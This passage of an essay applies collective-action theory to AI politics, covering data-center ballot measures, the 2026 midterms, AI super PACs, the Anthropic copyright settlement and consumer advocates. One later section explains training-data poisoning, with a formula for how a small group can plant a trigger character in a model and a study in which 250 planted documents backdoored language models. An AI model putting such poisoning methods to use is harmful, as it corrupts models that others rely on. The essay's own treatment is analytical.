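Olson expected people to vote even where they would not pay dues, because voting takes so little effort. A local ballot measure takes even less, since someone who has already come to vote for a senator needs only another minute to answer a question about data centers. Even a citizen who would never send $10 to a campaign may well answer it.

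A voter can vote on a question only if somebody has put it on the ballot. Somebody has to draft it, find out what the law requires, and collect signatures outside shops. A handful of committed people did this work, and a much larger number then voted, which took almost no effort. Oliver and Marwell would have called the first group a critical mass.

Because voting takes little effort, the results are compatible with Olson's logic, but they still matter. If a few dozen organizers can bring in thousands of voters whenever a question reaches the ballot, a large group can win that question without a permanent lobby. It still needs one afterward, when a developer goes to court or asks the state legislature to overrule the town, because such decisions rarely appear on a ballot.

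The method people can use also depends on law. Ohio had 21 of Lundry's 47 measures, and its residents can force a public vote on many local decisions. Where residents lack that right, they have to persuade their officials or replace them. Americans have never been able to call a national referendum, so on federal policy they can only vote for candidates, each of whom takes positions on many other issues.

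### Was it an election about AI?

On the same day as the local votes, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Several of them had campaigned against data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and beat him by about five points. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt approvals for new data centers and defeated the governor, Greg Abbott.

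Voters were worried about AI. In September, 70 percent of more than 7,000 adults told NBC News they were more worried than excited about it, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026). By Election Day, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. The AP Voter Poll, a much larger survey, put the figure at about six in ten, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026).

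Voters also wanted the government to act. In Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), a survey of 3,000 midterm voters, those who wanted more regulation against AI's risks led by 48 points, and those who wanted guardrails to stop data centers from raising energy costs led by 50. Navigator asked people to choose between what it called a progressive and a conservative position. Few people would object to a safeguard against higher bills, so the margins probably overstate support for any particular law.

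It is much less clear whether the worry changed anyone's vote, and the answer depends heavily on how pollsters asked the question. Lundry collected several results, and Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, adds one from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm.

| Poll | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |
| TrueDot | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
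| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were a "crucial" factor | About 25% |
| TrueDot, asking first whether candidates' positions on data centers mattered at all | Those positions had at least some influence | 33% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, asking directly how much candidates' positions mattered | Those positions had "a lot" or "some" influence | 57% |

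OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and has an obvious interest in a low figure. But TrueDot assigned people at random to its two ways of asking about influence, so the 24-point gap must come almost entirely from the wording. When people could first say that the issue had not mattered, many did. NBC's figure of 56 percent is probably too high for the same reason. In that poll, 89 percent of voters also named the cost of living as a crucial or major factor, and 90 percent government corruption.

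In the same Navigator survey, inflation and the cost of living motivated voters most (Xu, Tang and Smedley, *The Receipts*, 2026). About four in ten voters told the AP they wanted to express opposition to President Donald Trump (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Voters often turn against the president's party in midterm elections, and this time prices were rising and the country was at war with Iran. Brown and Hinojosa might therefore have won without mentioning data centers.

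Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults. Opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographic differences. This is some evidence that the issue helped Democrats. But Trump had promoted data centers loudly, so people who disliked him may have turned against data centers for that reason. A stronger test would compare Democrats who campaigned on the issue with similar Democrats who didn't, in districts that had voted alike before.

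The local measures are better evidence of what people think about data centers, because voters could reject a data center without rejecting a party. In Lundry's view, voters were angry about the cost of living, and a data center was one cause they could see and vote against.

### Two funds with money from AI companies

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman. OpenAI's staff had opposed Brockman's second donation. Public First wants stricter rules, and some of its money comes from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

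Public First says it spent more than $63 million and that ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and backed 48 candidates. When NDTV Profit reported the results, 41 of them had won and two races were undecided. Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and would have won anyway, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it was better at winning elections.

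Both networks spent most heavily in the primaries. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analyzed campaign finance records shortly before the general election and found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The final share may be higher, because two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in the last weeks on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That sum is about 6 percent of the $79 million that one tracker found AI super PACs had spent on House and Senate seats.

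The most expensive fight was the June primary in which Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI law, ran for Congress. Sledge puts spending by both networks at $21.3 million, while Stan puts it at about $23 million, with more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. NDTV Profit reports nearly the same figures as Stan. Sledge used federal filings, while the larger total may include Public First's own estimate or costs that don't count as direct spending on a candidate. On either total, Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by at least $5 million.

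Bores lost although the network on his side spent more, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Some coverage was therefore misleading in describing the race simply as a victory for industry money. The attack on Bores may still have frightened other politicians. It also brought AI safety advocates into the contest and made Leading the Future so controversial that the group avoided most close races in the autumn.

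Public First shows that a patron can fund the public's side of an argument with tens of millions of dollars without asking the public for dues. It also has the usual weakness of groups that depend on patrons, and its patron, Anthropic, belongs to the industry it wants to regulate. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules and also expect to bear them more easily than its rivals, and we cannot tell from the donations which motive matters more. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit connected with Public First on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections, but such a gift can still free other money for that purpose.

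The agenda of the Public First network reflects the interests of its donors. Among the candidates it supported, Valerie Foushee has promised to regulate chatbots and require transparency about generative AI, and Celeste Maloy has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Such laws could protect the public from serious dangers, but they would do little for a graduate who can't find a first job and has no say in how Public First spends its money.

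### After the election

The Congress that voters elected in November does not take office until January 2027, so its new members have so far only made promises. They include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado.

They will find it hard to pass a federal law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the day after the election ABC News projected 54 seats for Democrats, with two races undecided (Zahn, 2026, *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows*). The president can also veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman pointed to the 60-vote rule. His side can block a bill without winning over the public if 41 senators refuse to allow a vote.

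Congressional investigations need only a majority, and Senator Ed Markey has promised the industry many subpoenas, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). A hearing can let scattered people learn that others share their problem, as the television program about strip searches did. But members of Congress will choose which problems to investigate, and will probably start with those that voters already complain about.

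The AI industry's spending has not bought it reliable allies either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective predicts that politicians will fear voters more than the industry's spending. That may hold while AI is in the news every week, but industry lobbyists will still be there in three years, when voters may be worried about something else.

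### Bills, jobs and children

Residents got furthest with complaints about bills, water and noise. In TrueDot's survey, 23 percent of voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, compared with 15 percent who named harms from AI itself. Households receive an electricity bill every month, so they can see for themselves that they are paying more. They suspect a data center, though they may be wrong about how much of the increase it caused.

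Opposition to data centers can grow without people becoming more hostile to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports a survey in which the share of Americans against new data centers in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months, while their views of AI's overall effect on the country did not change. So a company that paid for its own power and kept its buildings quiet might satisfy many of the protesters without changing its AI.

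Children got a hearing because a few parents had suffered terribly and could describe what had happened. Jobs have had a lot of attention but much less action. Seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and canvassers heard the same fear at the door. But none of the November measures gave voters a way to act on it, and a town can't make a bank hire trainees the way it can refuse to rezone a field.

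None of the main reasons people gave pollsters for opposing data centers had to do with people becoming worse at their work. The closest concern was about schools, where a growing number of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI was doing more harm than good. Parents may eventually object to the loss of skill on behalf of their children, whose report cards and exams can reveal it, but adults who lose a skill at work have no one in a similar position to notice.

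Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said in a *Newsweek* webinar a week after the election that voters were angry less about any particular use of AI than about a world "less and less in their control," as Mills reports. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23 percent cited the data centers themselves. Voters still seem to have considerable power, since Republican candidates distanced themselves from data centers as the vote approached and a wealthy super PAC stayed out of most close races. Governments in 2026 still needed their citizens' votes and most of their taxes, so the election is good evidence against the claim that citizens have already lost their voice, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if AI companies paid for most of the budget.

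Voters were also more willing to restrict data centers than to give themselves a general say over development. On measures about whether to allow data centers in a town, restrictions won 81 percent of the vote on average. Five measures that dealt only with procedure, such as requiring a public vote on large developments, averaged 51 percent. Five small places are limited evidence, and Harwood lowered the average. About three-quarters of 430 voters there rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved a large industrial project.

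## Who could speak for people who never organize?

The residents and parents who challenged AI companies knew something was wrong, but the law sometimes lets one person act for thousands of others who have never complained and may not know they could. Cheap communication might also let people organize with far less effort than Olson assumed. Either could replace a membership organization for at least some people who will never join one.

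### A lawsuit people join by doing nothing

In a class action, a court allows a few people to sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. Under the original American rule, the others often had to sign up before the result could apply to them, which kept classes small. Amendments in 1966 let judges treat people as members of certain classes unless they asked to leave. According to the *USA National Report* (2020), this allowed classes of hundreds of thousands or millions of people. Betson and Tidmarsh (2012) note that few people leave when they can.

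Automatic membership removes most of the free riding, because members have no contribution to withhold. If the suit succeeds, the court deducts the lawyers' fee from the award before dividing it, so everyone who collects pays a proportional share. A person who opts out avoids the fee but gets none of the money. Someone still has to fund the suit until it ends. A lawyer who works for part of the award does this as a business, much like the political entrepreneurs who build lobbies.

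The largest example involving AI is *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on the authors' books was lawful, but that keeping more than seven million pirated books in a central library violated their rights, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. Anthropic agreed that summer to settle for $1.5 billion.

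According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the settlement covers 482,460 books, at about $3,000 each before fees and costs. Administrators collected addresses from publishers, authors' groups, the Copyright Office and Amazon, and their notices reached people connected with 99.5 percent of the books. By April 2026, claims covered 91.3 percent of the books, an exceptionally high rate for a class action. Only 350 people or firms validly opted out. Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026) reports that the first payments went out in November, and that the novelist Courtney Milan said authors should get about $2,200 per book at first, with more to follow.

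The lawyers could profit from a case that no author would have gained by funding alone. They valued their time at $27.1 million and had spent another $2.6 million, so the case cost about 2 percent of the fund it won. Under Olson's condition for acting alone, an author would have gained by paying for it herself only if she owned more than 2 percent of the listed books, or about 9,600. A large publisher might own that many, but no author comes close. The court awarded the lawyers $101.6 million, nearly 7 percent of the fund. On these figures, the case was worth bringing for them if they thought they had at least a 29 percent chance of such an award. The true threshold was probably lower, because they valued their time at rates of up to $2,250 an hour, which include a profit.

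A class action can therefore win money for people who did not know they had a claim, but they have to learn of it to be paid. About 42,000 of the books were still unclaimed by April, and owners who had not opted out still lost the right to sue over the pirated copies. One author in Mexico learned of the case from a friend the day after the opt-out deadline. The judge let her opt out late, partly because she had also had a stroke, but refused most of the other late requests.

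### Nobody owns the job she didn't get

The authors had a strong claim because each owned the copyright to a book Anthropic had copied. The law set damages of at least $750 per book for ordinary infringement, so they did not have to prove lost sales. The downloads also left a record of which books Anthropic had taken, and lawyers could match those books with their registered owners.

Even authors did not share these advantages equally. The class covered only books that the Copyright Office had registered in time. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) observes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class. The judge told them they could not object because the settlement left their rights intact, and they were still free to sue. But an author whose book was never registered would have to register it and then prove her actual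 losses, which may be smaller than the cost of a lawyer.

The settlement also paid no one for having to compete with AI. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, Alsup thought this complaint was like objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works." But two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote in *Kadrey v. Meta* that a flood of machine-made books could count against an AI company, although the authors in his court had not shown that this was happening. Manatt's *Making Sense of the First Two … Gen AI Fair Use Rulings* calls the two decisions often contradictory. If Chhabria's view prevails, authors may be able to sue over lost readers, but they would be suing as the owners of books, and most people whose work AI can do own nothing comparable.

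Programmers who never learned to find errors chose to use an AI assistant, each in their own way, so a court would struggle to find a common wrong that it could decide for all of them at once. It would also struggle to put a price on their loss. A citizen whose government listens to her less has no damages to claim. Many online services make users agree to settle disputes one at a time in private arbitration, and in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the Supreme Court upheld contracts that rule out class actions in this way.

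Rejected job applicants have come somewhat closer. Derek Mobley says screening software from Workday rejected him for more than a hundred jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge let him invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination suit. They have to sign up because age discrimination suits still follow the older opt-in model. The law he relies on does not protect anyone under 40, so it cannot help graduates in their early twenties. It also covers unfair choices among applicants, not decisions to hire fewer people.

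Lawyers who depend on fees will look for cases that pay. The legal scholar John Coffee complained in the 1980s that class-action reformers had given too little attention to lawyers' incentives. In the Anthropic case, the lawyers asked for $300 million, then lowered the request to $187.5 million, and got just over half of that. By Authors Alliance's rough calculation, they still earned about $2,953 an hour, while each author who had led the suit received $15,000. Both judges also objected to a plan to share fees with three firms the court had never appointed, according to Legal Newsline's *Judge gives final nod to $1.5B Anthropic settlement; Lawyers’ fees cut again*. Judges can restrain lawyers only after someone has brought a case, and they cannot make anyone bring one that would not pay.

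The legal scholar Richard Epstein (2003) accepted that class actions can help by combining claims too small to pursue alone, but worried that they sometimes impose far more liability than the separate claims would add up to. Anthropic faced potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which must have encouraged it to settle. A company could face similar pressure to settle a weak claim.

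Some authors asked for changes other than money, such as deleting the AI models or ending the use of scanned books for training. The judge said the settlement could not provide these, though Anthropic did have to destroy the pirated files. The requests the judge turned down are the more relevant ones for anyone worried about losing a skill or a profession.

### Advocates who need no members

When an American electricity company asks to raise its rates, a public official often argues on behalf of the households that would pay. Most states have such a consumer advocate, who can demand documents from the company, hire expert witnesses and appeal the decision. Taxes or a small charge on utilities usually fund the office, so customers pay for it whether or not they have heard of it. The office therefore avoids free riding much as governments do in Olson's account.

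Suppose an advocate's office costs $4 million a year in a state with two million households. The utility has invested $5 billion of its shareholders' money, and the advocate persuades the regulator to allow a return on it a quarter of a percentage point lower than it otherwise would. That saves customers $12.5 million a year. The office costs each household $2 a year and saves it $6.25, and few people would spend an evening reading a rate filing to save that much.

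In *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector* (2014), Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller compared decisions across states and found that regulators tended to allow utilities lower returns where there was a consumer advocate. States that create such an office may already be friendlier to consumers, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect. In *Stipulations, the consumer advocate and utility regulation in Florida* (2009), Stephen Littlechild found that settlements the state's advocate negotiated with electricity companies accounted for most of the rate reductions by value. The companies often got more flexible accounting rules in return, so some of the savings may have been less generous than they looked.

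Ohio's consumer advocate has already helped protect households from one cost of AI. It backed a settlement that requires large new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity capacity they request, even if they use less. Regulators approved it in July 2025. Without such a rule, other customers might have had to pay for power lines built for data centers that never opened. Households got this protection without organizing, and many probably don't know they have it.

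But the advocate depends on politicians who may prefer a quieter one. In 2011 Ohio's legislature cut the same office's budget by about half. An advocate who regularly faces the same few companies may also adopt their views, or hope to work for one of them later. The public does not follow the proceedings, so it cannot easily tell whether a settlement was a sensible compromise or conceded too much. Union members, by contrast, can vote out a leader who disappoints them.

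An advocate without members also has to decide what the people she represents would want. For electricity this is fairly simple, since nearly everyone prefers a lower bill, although cheap power today may mean unreliable power later. The public's interest in AI is much harder to identify. The same person may like her chatbot, fear for her daughter's career and own shares in the chatbot's maker through her pension. An advocate could pursue any of these interests in good faith, and would probably choose the one that was easiest to prove or that her own profession cared about.

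Even so, an advocate with the power to demand information could help people who don't know what they have lost. For example, she could require hospitals to report how many growths their doctors find with the software on and with it off, and she could publish the results. No patient could do this, and no doctor has much reason to. But utility advocates argue before a regulator who must set a rate. No regulator sets an acceptable level of skill for most occupations, so an AI advocate would often have evidence that nobody has the authority to act on.

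European law gives a similar role to private organizations. Under the Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since 2023, organizations approved by a national government can sue companies for breaking any of a long list of EU laws, which now includes the AI Act. An organization that only wants to stop a practice does not have to find victims or prove that anyone lost money. This avoids the problems Smuha described when people don't know about an injury or have lost too little to complain. If the organization seeks compensation for consumers, each country decides whether they must sign up, but those who live in another country always must.

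An association can go to court for people who never organize, but it still needs a right that the court is willing to enforce. In 2025 a consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked a court to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It was acting for millions of people, most of whom had never objected. The court refused because it thought Meta probably had a legitimate interest in using the posts.

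The Directive also protects people only as consumers. It doesn't cover someone who uses AI at work or is rejected by an employer's software, even if she has suffered more than any customer. Approved organizations must fund each case, and they normally pay the other side's costs if they lose. They will therefore pick a few cases they expect to win, and may favor those that bring in donations.

### What a click is worth

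When Olson wrote, contacting a large group was expensive. Arthur Lupia and Gisela Sin argued in *Which public goods are endangered?* (2003) that some of his conclusions depended on the communication technology of his time. Newer technology lets an organizer contact a large group at little cost, and can show its members who has contributed. Both changes should make a group's size less of an obstacle to organizing.

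W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg went further in *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012). They studied protests such as Occupy Wall Street, in which people shared their own stories under a loose slogan ("We are the 99 percent") without joining anything. Someone who posts about losing her home may do so to be heard. If so, she isn't making a sacrifice for the group, and others have little to free ride on. In networks like these, digital platforms did much of the work that an organization's staff would once have done.

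These networks are probably most useful to people who know what has happened to them but not that it has happened to others. Graduates, for example, could report the results of their job applications in one place and see that employers had hired fewer of them than the year before, without waiting for a university to publish the figures. This would work only if someone thought to collect the reports and the previous year's graduates had also reported their results.

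It is much less clear how much people will do once they have joined. More than a million people joined the Save Darfur campaign's Facebook page. Kevin Lewis, Kurt Gray and Jens Meierhenrich found in *The Structure of Online Activism* (2014) that fewer than three in a thousand ever gave money through the page, and that most never recruited anyone else. Some may have given elsewhere, but a politician would still have been wrong to count every member as an activist.

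The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that a large march used to show politicians that a capable organization stood behind it, because organizers needed months to arrange buses, food and loudspeakers. An equally large crowd can now gather within days. It may be just as angry, but it has not shown that it can do anything afterward, and it may have no one who can negotiate for it.

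Letters to officials lose value for the same reason. If a person who earns $30 an hour spends an hour writing a letter, the official who reads it knows that the subject is worth at least $30 to her. If an AI assistant writes the letter in a minute, he knows only that the subject is worth at least 50 cents to her, and he may doubt that a real person sent it.

Officials had reason to doubt this before chatbots were common. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign supporting repeal that submitted about 8.5 million comments in the names of real people, most of whom had not agreed. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal had used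 software to submit 7.7 million under invented names.

Language models make such comments harder to detect because they can word each one differently. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health program for the poor. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people he later tested did no better than chance at telling them from comments written by humans. Weiss told the officials what he had done, and they removed the comments. In a larger experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, who answered the machine-written emails almost as often as the human-written ones.

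That result is partly encouraging, because a night-shift worker who writes poorly can now send her representative a clear letter and will probably get an answer. But if legislators can't tell her letter from a thousand that a lobbyist made up, they may stop reading any of them. This should be less of a problem for federal agencies, which are supposed to weigh the arguments and evidence in comments rather than count them. Agencies could also verify people's identities, but that would take more effort for ordinary citizens than for a firm that submits comments for a living. None of this helps someone who hasn't noticed that she was injured, because she has no reason to write.

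### Training the company's model for it

Users of an online service supply the data used to train its owner's models. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Moritz Hardt, Eric Mazumdar, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Tijana Zrnic studied what a group of users could achieve by changing that data together.

Suppose that a job site trains a model to recognize people's skills from their résumés. A fraction α of its users agree to add an unusual character to the text, and all of them list the same skill. They want the model to learn to assign that skill to anyone whose résumé contains the character. Let S be the probability that it does so when a person adds the character. If the model is the best possible fit to the data it learned from, then

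S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the character. Δ measures how strongly those résumés point to some other skill, and is at most 1. The formula works because the model can learn what the character signals only from the résumés that contain it. If few other résumés contain it, the group's résumés make up most of those that do, even though they are a tiny part of the whole. When the model fits the data slightly less well than the best possible model, the guarantee is somewhat weaker.

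With Δ at its worst value of 1, the formula guarantees the following chances of success:

| Group's share of the data | Character occurs naturally in 1 of 100,000 résumés | Character occurs naturally in 1 of 1,000 résumés |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 90% | No guarantee |

On a site with 100 million users, 0.01 percent is 10,000 people. Hardt and his coauthors trained more than 2,000 language models on tens of thousands of real résumés and found that small groups did about as well as the researchers' theory predicted.

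Later research has mostly supported the idea, with some qualifications. Joachim Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) used a music service's published recommendation model to test whether fans could promote a little-known artist by adding a song at well-chosen positions in their playlists. Fans who controlled less than 0.01 percent of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared equally often. Omri Ben-Dov and colleagues (2024) showed that a group's success depends heavily on how a company trains its model, which users seldom know. Other studies have found that two groups can undermine each other's efforts, and that some training methods meant to protect privacy make a group less effective.

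These strategies reduce Olson's problem because, if the model rewards only people who use the secret character, the group can keep the benefit from those who didn't help, and it is no longer a collective good for all job seekers. But thousands of people would have to keep the secret, and outsiders who learned it could use it too. The company could also remove the character from its data as soon as somebody told it. The method also assumes that users control both the text and the answer the model learns to associate with it. When an employer's hiring decisions supply the answer, applicants can change only the text.

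According to Reis, research on algorithmic collective action has concentrated on platform users and gig workers. These groups know which system they want to change, but a student who is slowly failing to learn a trade could not restore her skill by changing any particular model's output. Someone also has to design the strategy first, so the group needs a leader with technical ability as well as energy.

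The same technique works for anyone who can add to a model's training data. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 planted documents could make language models produce nonsense whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. The number of documents needed hardly changed with the size of the model. This would help small groups of citizens if it held for more useful goals, but a company or government can use 10,000 false accounts without having to persuade 10,000 people to take part.

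### Selling together

People could instead refuse to supply data until they get better terms. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users do this through organizations they trust. These organizations would negotiate pay, what a company may use the data for, and what it must report.

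Vincent and colleagues start from the fact that information takes effort to produce but almost none to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero. They expect AI to make this worse by making it easier to extract value from public information. People already give companies data in return for free services, through billions of small exchanges that don't seem worth bargaining over individually. Vincent and colleagues want governments to clarify or expand what antitrust law allows, so that information producers can bargain together without risking prosecution as a cartel.

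That would remove the legal obstacle that freelance translators face, but not the economic one. A news site that stays outside the coalition can license its articles to an AI company while its rivals hold out. Each additional holdout also matters less if the company already has similar material from somebody else. The coalition is roughly like farmers who try to keep their crops off the market. Alsup's ruling weakens it further, because an AI company may be able to buy a single copy of a book and train on it without a license. The coalition would have more leverage over information that does not exist yet, such as tomorrow's news or new medical records.

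A trusted organization might notice uses of data that its members would miss, and could demand reports that no single user would get. But it can speak only for people who have joined or whom the law has put in its care. Vincent and colleagues also focus mainly on people who produce information, and someone whose work has become unnecessary may have little new information to sell.

### An agent for everyone

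AI might reduce the effort of organizing to almost nothing. In the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, imagines everyone having an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts by bargaining if bargaining took no time, effort or money. Residents' agents might agree overnight on how much a noisy business should pay each household, even if the residents would never have held a meeting.

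In the earlier example, 100 million citizens could each save $15 by contributing 20 cents to a campaign. Their agents could discover the harmful rule, explain it and collect the money for a fraction of a cent. That would remove the costs of information and postage, but the free-rider problem would remain, because an agent perfectly loyal to one citizen would advise her to keep her 20 cents and let the others pay.

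Agents could do better if they could make binding promises that depend on what the others promise. In Battaglini and Palfrey's scheme, an organizer picks as many volunteers as she needs. This partly answers Olson's objection to pledges, and agents could carry it out in seconds. But even with faster communication, the scheme would still fail in very large groups when the number of people needed grows too fast with the population.

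Companies will have agents too, possibly better ones. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain with each other as buyers and sellers. Some models consistently got better deals for their side, and a few overspent or accepted unreasonable prices. If a citizen uses a free agent against one that a company has paid to improve, she may bargain more often than before but also lose more often. An agent would still help her in cases where she now gets nothing because she never bargains.

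Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, are more concerned about who decides what agents can do. They studied the history of four earlier tools that were supposed to act for users: ad blockers, recommendation systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters. They conclude that people's individual results and their collective ability to challenge decisions "can move in opposite directions." Their clearest example is spam filtering, where inboxes became much cleaner while organized opposition to the rules for sorting mail collapsed.

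Ad blockers show how this can happen. A few volunteers kept a public list of addresses to block, and anyone who disagreed with them could copy the list and change it. By one estimate, Adblock Plus alone had about 100 million users. Olson would have recognized this as a good that a handful of people supplied to everyone. In 2019 Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, announced new limits on what Chrome browser extensions could do. It cited security and speed, and the old system did have weaknesses. But the change also made blocking less flexible without banning anything, so users had no obvious moment to protest.

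Four histories cannot prove that the pattern is general, and Gamba and colleagues grant that other explanations fit parts of them. Better software may simply have beaten the spammers. If users' mail improved, what they lost depends on whether their interests stay aligned with the company's. If those interests later diverge, people who have had no reason to organize for twenty years will have no organization to turn to.

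Gamba and colleagues see a similar arrangement forming around AI agents. Most large providers now connect agents to other services through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in late 2024 and later gave to an industry foundation. Platform companies hold the seats on its governing board, and groups that represent users have no formal standing there. The rules are new enough to change, but few people outside the industry have heard of them.

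The design matters most for people who don't know they are losing anything, because an agent could detect the loss before they do. It could count the mistakes a programmer still finds without help and tell her when the number falls. It could compare her job rejections with those of strangers. But the developer chooses what the agent measures, and a company that earns money when people rely on its product has little reason to build an agent that advises them to rely on it less. An independent group could build one if the protocol gave it the necessary access. A similar arrangement has survived in browsers. The ad blocker uBlock Origin still works in full on Firefox, whose developers kept the older rules for extensions, though Chrome users have to switch browsers to get it.
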